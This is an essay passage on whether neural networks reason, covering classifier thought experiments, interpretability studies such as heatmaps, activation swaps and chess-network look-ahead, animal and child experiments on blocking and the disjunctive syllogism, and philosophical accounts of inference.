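The top three rows fit every mechanism, and photographs like these probably make up most of an ordinary test set. The third row can tell the mechanisms apart if the experimenter blurs the dog and reads off the probability instead of the label. The probability is then 0.92 for a network that adds the evidence from the collar and the leash, 0.68 for one that has learned from enough leashed animals that the two cues overlap, and 0.60 for a chain in which the leash has no effect once the collar is in view.

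### Which cues the network uses

These predictions assume that the network responds to collars and leashes at all. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known demonstration that a network may respond to something else. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The paper compares a deep network with a classifier that used an older method, based on statistics of local image features. Both recognised horses and other objects with excellent accuracy.

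To find out what the classifiers relied on, they divided each output among the pixels of the image, working backwards through the layers:

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

Here f(x) is the output for image x, and R_p is the share that pixel p receives. Colouring the pixels by their shares gives a heatmap. For some horse pictures, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a line.

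Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar ones. It found that the older classifier arrived at "horse" in four ways: from a horse with a rider, a source tag in an upright picture, a source tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other surroundings of horse riding. When they cut the tag out of pictures, the older classifier's decision weakened considerably, but the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

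The deep network also used a shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the borders added to make pictures square, which were mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Nobody had noticed this when looking through the heatmaps by hand.

Grouped heatmaps of dog photographs could show that a network relies on collars in some and on leashes in others, but they are less useful for showing how it combines the two. Suppose an adding network outputs 0.5 for each cue it finds, and a combining network outputs 1 if it finds both and 0 otherwise. Both networks output 1 for a picture with both cues, so a method that divides the output between the cues and treats them alike produces identical heatmaps, with 0.5 for each cue. Covering the collar distinguishes the networks, because the adding network's output falls to 0.5 and the combining network's to 0.

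A network may also ignore a cue it could have learned. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made small black-and-white images of three classes. Each image contained two cues, either of which was enough to identify the class. One was a scatter of dots, which lay either all over the image, near its centre, or near its corners. The other was a set of three symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign, in random positions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Guessing would give 33%.

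| Trained on images with | Tested on both cues | Tested on symbols only | Tested on dots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97 | 33 | 96 |
| Symbols only | 68 | 100 | 39 |
| Dots only | 79 | 33 | 99 |
| Both cues, with the wrong dots in 23% of images | 96 | 85 | 77 |

Networks trained on both cues learned nothing about the symbols, although the same kind of network learned them perfectly when they were the only cue. Making the dots less reliable was enough for the networks to learn both cues. Calling the preferred cue "less abstract" may overstate the finding, because Wolnitza and Dellen define a cue's level of abstraction by how many training steps the network needs to learn it. The finding is roughly that networks learn the quicker cue and then stop.

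Collars and leashes never appear together in the training photographs, so the danger of missing a cue is smaller for them than for relations. If a leash in the training photographs is nearly always attached to an animal, the leash's appearance and its attachment are equally good cues, and the appearance is probably quicker to learn. A network that learned only the appearance would do well until it was tested on unattached leashes, such as those on a shop shelf.

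### Whether the cues came from separate examples

The shelf tests rule use only if the training data included no shops, and a photograph of a dog with both cues tests combination only if no training photograph contained both. Searching the training data to check this is harder than it sounds. The photographs are labeled "dog", not "dog with a leash", so someone has to look through them or run a detector that will miss a few. People also find only what they think to look for. Researchers used a collection of fewer than 10,000 pictures for years without noticing the source tags. The search also has to include data from any earlier training, since developers often start with a network already trained on other images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with their deep network.

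Withholding data gives firmer evidence. Suppose a network outputs 0.68 for the two cues together, which is the correct value where leashes clip to collars. The experimenter removes every photograph that shows both and retrains the network. If the output rises to 0.92, the network had learned the correction from those photographs, and without them it simply adds the evidence from the two cues. If the output stays at 0.68, the network must have got the correction elsewhere, perhaps from other gear that comes in pairs, such as saddles and bridles.

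Training-data attribution applies the same idea to single examples:

influence of example i = output after training with i − output after training without i

For 10,000 photographs this would take 10,000 further training runs, so researchers estimate the influence from the slopes of the loss and the output. Domingos's formula can provide this estimate when its conditions hold, because each term in its sum is one training example's contribution. In the two-cue unit, another photograph with both cues would have a similarity of 3 to the test photograph, compared with 2 for a photograph with only a collar or only a leash. A stray training photograph of a dog with both cues would therefore tend to rank high on the list of influences, where the experimenter could find it.

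*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) used estimates of this kind to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions drew on different documents. For mathematical questions, the influential documents mostly did not contain the answer. They often demonstrated a procedure, such as a formula or code, and the same documents tended to influence many questions of the same type.

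This is evidence that the models did not simply retrieve stored answers to the mathematical questions. It fits a model that has learned a procedure and applies it to new numbers. But attribution is about where a network's abilities came from, not what the network does in a forward pass. If the influence on the dog photograph were spread evenly over photographs of collars and leashes, that would confirm that the answer drew on both groups, but the same would be true of a network that only adds.

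### Whether the combination depends on how causes combine

Psychologists have asked a similar question about animals. In Pavlovian conditioning, a rat hears a tone, receives a shock to its feet, and comes to fear the tone. If two cues have each been paired with a shock, presenting them together usually produces more fear than either alone. This effect is called summation, and it resembles what the two-cue unit does with a collar and a leash.

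Blocking is the harder phenomenon to explain. An experimenter first shocks a rat after cue A, then gives the same shock after presenting A and a new cue X together. The rat ends up with little fear of X, although a shock followed X every time. Without the earlier training on A, it would have learned to fear X.

The standard associative explanation is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which changes the strength V_j of each cue present on a trial by

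ΔV_j = α_j · β · (λ − ΣV)

Here α_j and β are learning rates for the cue and the shock, λ is the greatest strength the shock can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all cues present. Training on A brings V_A close to λ. When X joins A, the term in brackets is already close to zero, so X gains almost no strength. The two-cue unit learns in nearly the same way, since gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to both the error and the cue's value. If the unit had already learned from photographs of collars to output "dog" with near certainty, it would learn very little about leashes from photographs showing both.

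Beckers, Miller and colleagues (2006), in *Reasoning Rats*, tested a different explanation, which other psychologists had proposed for people. On this account, a person in a blocking experiment makes an inference by modus tollens, from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P":

1. If A and X both cause the outcome, it should be stronger when both are present than when only A is.
2. It is no stronger when both are present.
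3. So A and X are not both causes. A is one, so X is not.

The inference assumes that the effects of causes add up. Someone who learned that causes of this kind do not add up would have no reason to dismiss X, so blocking should disappear. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, learning about other cues should make no difference. Earlier experiments with people supported the inferential account. Participants judged which foods caused an allergic reaction, and blocking largely vanished after they saw that two other foods together produced no stronger a reaction than either did alone. A demanding second task also reduced blocking without harming the learning of simple associations. *Additivity Pretraining and Cue Competition Effects* adds developmental evidence, reporting stronger blocking in six- to seven-year-olds than in four- to five-year-olds.

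Beckers and colleagues tested whether rats also respond to such information. They divided 72 rats into six groups and used cues that included a tone, a buzzer and a flashing light. Two groups received equally strong shocks after cue C, after cue D, and after C and D together, which gave them evidence that the effects of cues do not add together. The other four groups received as many shocks, but with combinations of cues that gave no such evidence.

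In the second stage, half the rats in each condition learned that A led to a shock, and the other half learned the same about B, an unrelated cue. Every rat then heard A together with X, a series of clicks, four times, followed by a shock each time. To measure fear of the clicks alone, the researchers played them while the thirsty rats were pressing a lever for water and recorded how much the pressing slowed. The table gives the size of the blocking effect, the difference between the rats trained on A and those trained on B, in standard deviations.

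| Earlier experience with other cues | Blocking effect |
|---|---|
| C, D, and C with D, all followed by the same shock | −0.07 |
| C, D and E separately | 1.53 |
| C alone, and D with E | 2.48 |

Blocking was strong in the last two conditions and absent in the condition where the rats had learned that two cues are no worse than one. None of the cues used to teach the rats this appeared in the later stages.

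Another experiment tested the second premise. If A alone already leads to the strongest shock a rat has ever felt, the rat can't tell whether X would have added anything. Blocking was absent when the shock was the strongest the rats had felt, and clear when they had previously felt a stronger one (effects of 0.01 and about 1.4). Simulations of the Rescorla–Wagner model predicted the opposite. But the converse of the original lesson, showing rats that two cues together bring a stronger shock, did not reliably increase blocking. Beckers and colleagues suggest that rats may assume this from the start, or that the experiment was too small to detect the effect.

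The psychologist Haselgrove replied in 2010 with an associative explanation, which *Is reasoning in rats really unreasonable?* (2011) reports and disputes. Five of the six cues were sounds, so they may have shared a common element, p, that the rats could learn about separately. If learning in the first stage went on until nothing changed, the strengths would have to satisfy

V_C + V_p = λ

V_D + V_p = λ

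V_C + V_D + V_p = λ

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives V_D = 0, so V_p = λ. All the fear would attach to the common element. The clicks also contain that element, so every rat in this condition would fear them fully, whatever it had learned about A. Blocking would not occur, and explaining its absence would not require an inference by the rats.

The reply depends on the phrase "until nothing changed". In *Is reasoning in rats really unreasonable?*, the simulation had to run through the whole first stage 148 times to reproduce the result, but the rats went through it once, over four days. Repeating the calculation within each trial instead predicted blocking in the condition where the rats showed none. The article proposes testing Haselgrove's account by playing the clicks immediately after the first stage. If Haselgrove is right, the rats that learned that cues do not add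 up should already fear the clicks more than the other rats do.

Beckers and colleagues accept that someone might devise an associative model that fits their results, and that association probably contributes to blocking in any case. Each group had only 12 rats, so the experiments are far from conclusive. But the design is useful because it varies information about how causes combine while keeping the training on the critical cues the same.

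The same can be done with a classifier. Suppose 20% of the subjects in a set of photographs are birds, and a cage alone or a feeder alone makes a bird 70% probable. Half the networks train on photographs in which a cage with a feeder also makes a bird 70% probable. The rest train on photographs in which the two together make a bird 96% probable, the result of adding the log-odds. All the networks then learn about collars and leashes from separate photographs, and the experimenter tests them on a photograph with both.

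A network that only adds would output 0.92 in either case, because it has separate weights for cages, feeders, collars and leashes. A network that had learned something general about how gear combines would give a lower probability if cages and feeders had not added up. Haselgrove's objection applies here too, since collars and cages might share a feature such as shiny metal. The experimenter could check by showing the networks a collar straight after the bird photographs. If a shared feature explains the result, the collar should already raise the score for "bird".

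For a model that accepts text as well as pictures, the sentence "In this town, every leash is clipped to a collar" could replace the bird photographs. The model's output for both cues together should then fall towards 0.68, while its output for a collar alone should stay at 0.60. This test is harder to pass by accident than one that only requires every score to fall.

### Swapping an internal state

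A network's answers alone rarely show whether it went through an intermediate conclusion. A stronger test is an interchange intervention, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Ye and colleagues did this with the middle entity in two-hop questions. Researchers can use a proposed mechanism to predict the resulting output before they run the intervention.

Suppose the experimenter takes the activation for "collar" from a photograph of a bare neck and inserts it while the network is processing a photograph with both cues and the rest of the dog blurred. With the numbers from earlier sections, the mechanisms predict:

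| Mechanism | Output before the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Combination detection, trained on leashed animals | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Chaining | 0.60 | 0.10 |

After the swap, the adding network still has the leash as evidence. The combining network's score changes little, because the collar added almost nothing to it when a leash was present. The chain depends entirely on the collar. To test for rule use, the experimenter could instead insert the activation for a saddle and see whether the score for "horse" rises, much as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California in a language model.

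A less demanding method is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a variable from the network's activations. As in the two-hop experiments, the activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. If a neuron responded perfectly to collars but its outgoing weights were all zero, a probe would detect collars with 100% accuracy, yet swapping the neuron's activation would never change the network's answer.

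Swaps have weaknesses too. If the network spreads "collar" over many neurons, replacing a few of them may have no effect even though the network uses the variable. Conversely, the copied activation may carry other information from its source photograph, such as fur colour. A control swap between two photographs that differ in fur colour but not in collars would reveal this.

### A chess network that seems to look ahead

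People can disagree about what a swap shows even when it succeeds. One of the most closely examined cases is the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Its policy network is a classifier that takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move in one forward pass. The full program also searches through possible continuations, but the researchers studied the network without that search.

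In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this network considers future moves or only recognises promising positions. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook then moves to h4 to deliver checkmate. A player who looks ahead chooses the knight move because of the rook move that follows, so the rook move is an intermediate conclusion, like the collar between the leash and the dog.

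They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, which made it less likely that a simple rule of thumb was enough. The network has a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares, so they could replace the state of a single square with one from a slightly altered position. This is a form of activation patching, which they compare to interchange interventions. They report three main results:

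- Replacing the state of the square where the player's next move but one would land (h4 in the example) greatly reduced the network's preference for the right move. In the tenth layer, the log-odds fell by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Even the most influential of the remaining squares averaged only 0.55. (These exclude the altered square and the square where the immediate move lands.)
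- One component often carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- A probe could read off the player's next move but one with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to longer sequences. Counting both players' moves, he found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and weak signs to the seventh. He also found evidence that the network considers alternative sequences, since disturbing the squares of one often led it to choose another. Probes could find the opponent's replies in the network, but replacing the states of their squares had no significant direct effect, which shows why probes and interventions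 have to be used together.

A commenter on Jenner's post announcing the results argued that the network may have learned patterns that span several moves, an objection that these experiments can't easily answer. One such pattern might be "knight to g6 is good when the king is in the corner, the rook can reach h4 and nothing guards h4". A network that stores this pattern also needs information about h4, and disturbing that information would also spoil its answer. But the network would not have worked through the moves, and it would fail on a combination that wasn't in its training data.

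Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between a pattern and a general method. A pattern could apply to one square, to a whole file, to every checkmate by a rook, or to trapping a queen as well as a king. He placed the network somewhere in the middle, noting that it used some of the same components in a wide range of positions. He also distinguished look-ahead from search, which would require comparing several lines of play. The original paper had claimed only look-ahead. Cruz's results partly support the claim of search, but a stored pattern could also have alternatives built into it.

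Another problem is that a network can show signs of look-ahead and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer favoured. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move, but the network's final choice was different. All the signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker. In one puzzle, cutting the link between the future square and the immediate one lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The link affected the output, but the network would have played the wrong move either way.

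Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe moves, since most of the lost solutions involved giving up a piece. When they pushed the network's internal state away from guarding against the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. That supports their explanation, but with the same push the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in another set that no layer had solved before, so the push must do more than uncover answers the network had already found. Tests of the dog classifier should likewise check whether a swap changes the label as well as the probability. The classifier could have a real chain from leash to collar to dog and still label the image a sheep because of a strong association between green fields and sheep.

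The commenter proposed an experiment to separate look-ahead from stored patterns. It would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, but leave one type of combination out of the checkmate examples. A network that looks ahead could still play through the moves it knows and find the mate, whereas one that relies on patterns would have no pattern for the missing type. Jenner thought the network would probably succeed if that type was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one.

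The chained training already has this property. A stored pattern such as "a leash means a dog unless the neck is bare" could imitate the chain, but the network could learn it only from leash photographs labelled "dog" or "other", and the training includes none. If swapping in a bare neck lowers the output for a leash from 0.55 to 0.10, such a pattern cannot be the reason. The swap would also lower the output if the network had merged leashes and collars into one feature during training, which it might have done. The earlier test with a slip lead and a visibly bare neck would distinguish a merged feature from the chain.

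## Whether a reasoner must treat its evidence as support

Even if an experiment showed that a network goes from "leash" to "collar" to "dog", a philosopher could still deny that the network had inferred anything. Since antiquity, philosophers have had much the same dispute about whether dogs make inferences.

### Chrysippus's dog

The story comes from Chrysippus, a Greek logician of the third century BC, whose own account is lost. A dog tracking an animal reaches a place where the path divides into three. It sniffs at two of the paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It behaves as if it had gone through a disjunctive syllogism:

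1. The animal went this way, that way or the other way.
2. It did not go this way, and it did not go that way.
3. So it went the other way.

Aberdein's *Logic for Dogs* traces the story through two thousand years of retelling. In March 1615, scholars at Cambridge debated before King James I whether dogs could make syllogisms. John Preston argued that a hound has the first premise in mind and gets the second by smell. Matthew Wren answered that dogs excel at smelling, not reasoning, and that the hound simply followed the scent. The king, a keen hunter, sided with Preston.

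Wren may have been right about hounds, but Aberdein points out that his answer doesn't settle whether a dog that smelled nothing on the third path would be reasoning. Philo of Alexandria, in the first century, thought that even then the dog acted from a natural capacity and not from logic. Thomas Aquinas wrote only that the dog ran on "as if he had used a syllogism". These views draw on Aristotle's distinction between appearances and beliefs. Animals have appearances, and simple processes can lead from one to another. But to have a belief, a creature must persuade itself that something is true, and Aristotle thought that animals could not.

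### Probabilities on a map

Rescorla (2009), in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, argues that one can explain the dog's behaviour equally well without a syllogism. His explanation comes from robotics, where a machine can keep a map of its surroundings and update probabilities over it. The companion paper *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* (2009) stresses that such maps have geometric rather than logical structure. A map can show three paths at different angles without containing a symbol for "or" or "not".

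Suppose the dog starts with a probability of 1/3 for each path, and its nose misses one scent in ten. After it has sniffed at two paths and smelled nothing,

P(third path) = 1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 1) = 0.83

The third path is now a good bet, so the dog takes it. If a cold made the dog miss half of all scents, the probability would be only 0.50, and the dog would do well to sniff again. (A defender of the syllogism could reply that a dog with a cold has reason to doubt the second premise.)

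An ordinary classifier can do the same calculation. It could have one label for each path, start all scores at zero, and subtract 2.30, the logarithm of 10, from a path's score when that path has no scent. With no scent on the first two paths, the softmax gives the third a probability of 0.83. The third path's score stays at zero, but its probability rises because the softmax makes the three probabilities sum to one. This constraint serves the same function as the "or" in the first premise.

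Rescorla calls this probabilistic reasoning but distinguishes it from deduction. He describes a position between Descartes, who thought that cognition required language, and Hume, who saw no fundamental difference between human and animal thinking. On this middle view, animals think, but differently from people. It is hard to say how their thinking differs, but one definite proposal is that they update a map.

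### Four cups

Developmental psychologists have studied whether young children use the disjunctive syllogism or something simpler. In the usual task, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two containers, then shows that one is empty. Mody and Carey (2016), in *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, found that 23-month-olds went to the other container in 78.5% of trials. Many animals also pass this test.

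However, a child can pass without representing "A or B". The child could just avoid the empty container and go to the other one in sight. Or the child could think "maybe A" and "maybe B" separately, rule out A, and try B because the reward might still be there. Learning that A is empty doesn't make the child any surer about B in either case.

Mody and Carey therefore used two pairs of cups and two stickers. An experimenter working behind a screen hid one sticker in each pair. A second experimenter then chose cup A, which was empty. A child who uses the syllogism should choose its partner, B, because B must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair only might. Under both simpler strategies, the three remaining cups are equally good choices. The turn ended when the first sticker was found, which gave the child a reason to choose well.

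The training trials used one pair of cups and a single cup, and the children saw a sticker go into the single cup. Each age group had 24 children, and guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

| Age | Chose the certain cup after seeing the sticker go in | Chose the certain cup when they had to infer it |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 47% | 36% |
| 3 years | 60% | 58% |
| 4 years | 71% | 64% |
| 5 years | 72% | 76% |

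The youngest children almost never chose the empty cup, but they spread their choices evenly over the other three. A classifier could fail in the same way. If a single softmax covers all four cups, ruling out A leaves B, C and D with a probability of one third each. A separate softmax for each pair connects A with B, so ruling out A gives B a probability of 1 and leaves C and D at 0.5 each.

Mody and Carey concede that their design cannot separate certainty about B from increased confidence in B, and Rescorla's explanation requires only increased confidence. They reply that the older children chose B as often when they had to infer where the sticker was as when they had seen it go in. This doesn't settle the matter, because the children also saw that A was empty. If there was no chance that they missed a sticker in A, updating probabilities raises the probability of B to 1.

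An older child could also have passed by choosing the other cup on the side where something had just happened. Mody and Carey considered this bias and dismissed it because the youngest children didn't show it, but that is weak evidence about five-year-olds. Newer experiments with different tasks do support their conclusion about three-year-olds. In *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, 73 children had to work out which of two gumball machines was certain to produce the gumball they wanted and which only might, and they reliably chose the certain one.

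Younger children may be capable of it too. Chan and Ganea found that children of two and a half did better than chance with four cups when someone told them which cup was empty. *A Continuity in Logical Development* (Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda, 2024) reports that 36 toddlers, some as young as 2.3 years, ruled out alternatives when learning words, learning facts about a person and working out who had won a race. The failures with the cups may therefore reflect the demands of that task.

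Real dogs have done less well than the one in Chrysippus's example. Mody and Carey describe a 2001 experiment in which dogs and children searched behind three screens. After finding nothing behind the first two, the dogs slowed down on the way to the third, whereas children aged four to six sped up, as if they now expected to succeed.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Some philosophers think that whether the child or the dog reasons depends on whether it treats the empty cup or the missing scent as support for its conclusion. Boghossian (2012) begins *What is inference?* with an everyday case in which he wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. This inference takes almost no effort, but it is conscious and voluntary, and Boghossian confines his account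 to thinking that is at least as deliberate.

One belief can cause another without any inference. Suppose remembering that it rained makes a man think of a friend who hates rain, and this leaves him convinced that the friend is ill. He has not inferred the illness from the rain. Boghossian's taking condition explains why. As Smithies quotes it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, a thinker who infers must take his premises to support his conclusion and must draw the conclusion "because of that fact". The man does not think that the rain supports his conclusion.

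If taking is a belief, Boghossian needs a third belief besides the two about rain, namely that those two support the conclusion that the streets are wet. He then has to get from three beliefs to the conclusion. If that step is an inference, the condition applies again and he needs a fourth belief, that the first three support the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll wrote a dialogue about this regress in 1895, in which a tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers and always asks for one more. If the step is not an inference, a set of beliefs can properly lead to a conclusion without any taking, and it is unclear why the first two could not have done so.

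In a reply to Boghossian, Wright (2012) concluded that philosophers should drop the condition. Smithies argues that it cannot explain all the inferential knowledge people ordinarily think they have, but does not claim that it is incoherent. Boghossian later conceded that quick inferences, such as the one about rain, seem to involve no taking state, though an adult would be capable of one.

*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes instead that a good account of inference must explain why nobody can sensibly draw a conclusion while denying that the premises support it. The explanation need not be a separate state of taking the premises to support the conclusion. It would be very odd, for example, to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". The dog classifier cannot make this mistake because it has no way to deny that its evidence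 supports its output. If a language model often made it, there would be good reason to doubt that the model was inferring its conclusions from the premises it gave.

If taking evidence as support means believing that it is support, the network that adds cues fails the condition. Its weight of 1.79 reflects how strongly collars supported "dog" in the training photographs, but no state of the network represents the claim that collars support "dog", so the network can't accept or reject that claim. The chaining network fails for the same reason. It estimates whether there is a collar and uses the estimate, but this extra step doesn't give it a belief that a collar is a reason to expect a dog. If taking were only a disposition to respond to the premises, both networks would meet the condition, but so would a thermostat.

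### Inference and association

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, try to keep what is right about taking while avoiding the regress. They describe someone too absorbed in a book to consciously notice her flat door opening. A moment later she finds herself believing that her roommate is home. The landlord is usually the one who comes in, so association alone should have made her think of him. But she knows that the landlord is abroad, and she plausibly inferred from this, without being aware of doing so, that the visitor was her roommate.

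Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish such an inference from an association in two ways. The inference follows a logical rule, such as modus ponens, that applies whatever the thoughts are about. It also responds to evidence. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that she has been the victim of a prank, immediately stops inferring "yellow" from "banana". An association weakens only through repeated exposure to bananas without yellow and yellow without bananas, not through argument.

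The rule is part of how the mind works, so the thinker does not need it as a further premise and no regress arises. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, making a transition of this kind is enough for implicit taking. Explicit taking also requires the thinker to be disposed to endorse the transition.

The adding network's link from collar to "dog" behaves mostly like an association. It weakens when training shows collars on other animals, and arguments cannot change it. However, it runs only from collar to "dog", whereas associations ideally run in both directions. The chaining network has no better claim to inference on this account. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss a system with a built-in step from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". They deny that this is inference because the rule is specifically about rain and streets, whereas a logical rule is not about any particular subject.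 The steps from leash to collar and from collar to dog are specific to their subjects in the same way. The BERT that Zhang and colleagues built by hand to do forward chaining would have a much better claim, since it applies its rules without regard to what the adjectives mean.

This account leaves out much that people call reasoning. It requires representations to have parts, as a sentence has words, and a map presumably lacks such parts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's follow-up, *Non-Inferential Transitions*, treats transitions between images as a separate kind. Rescorla's dog would then not be inferring, even though it updates its map in perfect agreement with probability theory. Anyone who thinks weighing evidence is central to reasoning will find this hard to accept.

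### Inference without reflection

In *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), Susanna Siegel allows for inference without reflection and extends it to perception. In one of her examples, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, the belief makes his blank face look angry, and she takes the look as proof that he is. Siegel thinks that Jill's visual experience can result from an inference even if Jill doesn't think about what supports what, and that the experience can be unreasonable because the belief behind it was.

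On this view, the lack of reflection does not disqualify either network. The chaining network could make a mild version of Jill's mistake. From a leash it estimates a 0.9 probability of a collar. If it passed this on as 1, it would treat an inferred collar as if it were visible, and its output would be 0.60 instead of 0.55. The adding network has no intermediate conclusion to overrate. But Siegel's view is about people, whose experiences and beliefs can reflect well or badly on them. When a classifier gives a leash too much weight, we usually blame whoever chose the training photographs. To blame the network, we would already have to assume that it can be reasonable or unreasonable, which is much of what is in dispute.

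Buckner's "Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'" examines comparative psychologists' long-standing practice of separating cognition from "mere association". His "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds" looks for the minimum an animal without language must do to infer rationally. Buckner proposes that practical inferences are fundamentally judgements about categories. An animal that judges a situation similar to ones in which some action succeeded may thereby have a reason to act. Its judgement is well founded if the features it compares fit the way its environment works. Buckner also wants the animal to have some control over its judgements, for example by being sensitive to how clear a case is.

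Buckner's account comes closer to the dog classifier than any of the others, because sorting things into categories is all the classifier does. The adding network's features fit its environment in an ordinary park, where collars and leashes do go with dogs, but not in the pet shop. The chain fits wherever leashes go with collars and collars go with dogs. Both networks lack control, since neither looks again or asks for a better photograph when its output is 0.55. A camera system that zoomed in on the animal's neck whenever the probability was close to 0.5 would have a simple form of control. Buckner's animals also act on their judgements to get what they want. A classifier wants nothing, so it may not meet even this minimal standard for reasoning.

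### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb connect neurons with reasons more directly. The method in their *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* starts from a set of situations, such as labelled photographs. A neuron's reasons vector is simply the list of its activations in those situations. The method treats each activation as a reason of that strength for thinking that the situation in question is the actual one. If the old probability of situation k is b_k and the neuron's activation there is x_k, the new probability is

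new b_k = e^(x_k) · b_k / Σ_j e^(x_j) · b_j

The neuron's strength for a proposition is half the logarithm of the factor by which this changes the odds:

strength = ½ · ln(new odds / old odds)

Take four equally probable photographs and a neuron that responds only to collars.

| Photograph | Activation | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a collar | 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
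| Dog with a leash | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Cat with nothing on | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Sheep with nothing on | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The probability of a dog rises from 0.50 to 0.81, so the odds rise from 1 to about 4.2, and the neuron supports "dog" with a strength of 0.72. It also supports "there is a collar" (1.00) and counts against "cat" (−0.57). One neuron can therefore be a reason for several things, which fits networks where a single neuron responds to several features.

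Hornischer and Leitgeb combine neurons by adding their vectors, on the idea that reasons add up like physical forces. A second neuron that responds only to the leash, also with an activation of 2, supports "dog" with the same strength of 0.72. Together the two neurons support "dog" with a strength of 1.00, not 1.44, because adding vectors does not in general add their strengths for a proposition.

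Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each digit, they took the 20 neurons in one hidden layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations the opposite way while the network looked at images of that digit. For nine of the ten digits, this always stopped the network from giving the right answer. They also tried to make the network name a chosen wrong digit by altering the 20 neurons that most strongly supported that digit, but for most digits this worked only about 60% of the time.

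These reasons may not make the network a reasoner. The vector depends only on when the neuron is active, so, like a probe, it can pick out a neuron that has no influence on the answer. An untrained network has reasons vectors too. Replacing the bare-necked cat in the table with a collared one that activated the collar neuron equally would reduce the neuron's strength for "dog" to zero, even though the network hadn't changed.

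A falling barometer is likewise a reason to expect rain, but only for the person who reads it, since the barometer draws no conclusion. In the digit network, by contrast, the interventions show that the answers depend on the neurons in question, so the reasons have some effect inside the system. The network could still be adding them up with fixed weights, as the two-cue unit does, or using them in a chain, and we can't tell which from the vectors alone.

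### Multiplying matrices

A sceptic may think this discussion is irrelevant because a neural network only multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers that each hold the weights of one layer. On this view, people read evidence and conclusions into the arithmetic.

The argument proves too much, because it would also imply that a computer never multiplies matrices and only changes voltages in transistors. If those voltage changes amount to multiplication, then one process can have two true descriptions at different levels. The vet's brain can also be described at a lower level, in terms of cells and chemicals, without mentioning dogs.

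A higher-level description such as "the network reasons" is good only if it clarifies something that the arithmetic leaves obscure. "It multiplies matrices" is true of both the adding network and the chaining network, so it doesn't distinguish them. "It reaches 'dog' by way of the collar" does, because we can predict from it that replacing the collar with a bare neck will make the chaining network stop answering "dog" despite the leash, while the adding network will still answer "dog". In principle we could get the same predictions by working through every multiplication, but we would not know which of the millions of numbers to change, or that the same change should matter for a photograph of a different animal.

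A higher-level description is better the more such predictions it gets right and the wider the range of cases they cover. "This calculator adds" is a good description if the display is right for any two numbers that fit on it. If the device merely stores the answers to ten sums, the description fails for other sums. "This network recognises dogs" becomes a worse description with every leashed sheep that the network mislabels as a dog, and "this network chains" would be a poor one if the swap worked only for a few chosen photographs.

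### People who match patterns

The opposite argument is that if human reasoning is also largely pattern matching, it seems unfair to deny that a network reasons just because it matches patterns.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers gave 46 language models and 142 people short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. There were 433 problems, and each person answered 55. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the task is to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. The correct answer is north. Other problems involved spilled water, pushed wagons and soup near a stove.

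People were right 71% of the time. They did worse when an irrelevant change made the scene less familiar. With cardinal directions, accuracy was 64% for distant places such as cities and 58% for nearby things such as paintings. People also expected effects where there were none, getting 92% right when an action changed an object's state and 79% when it did not.

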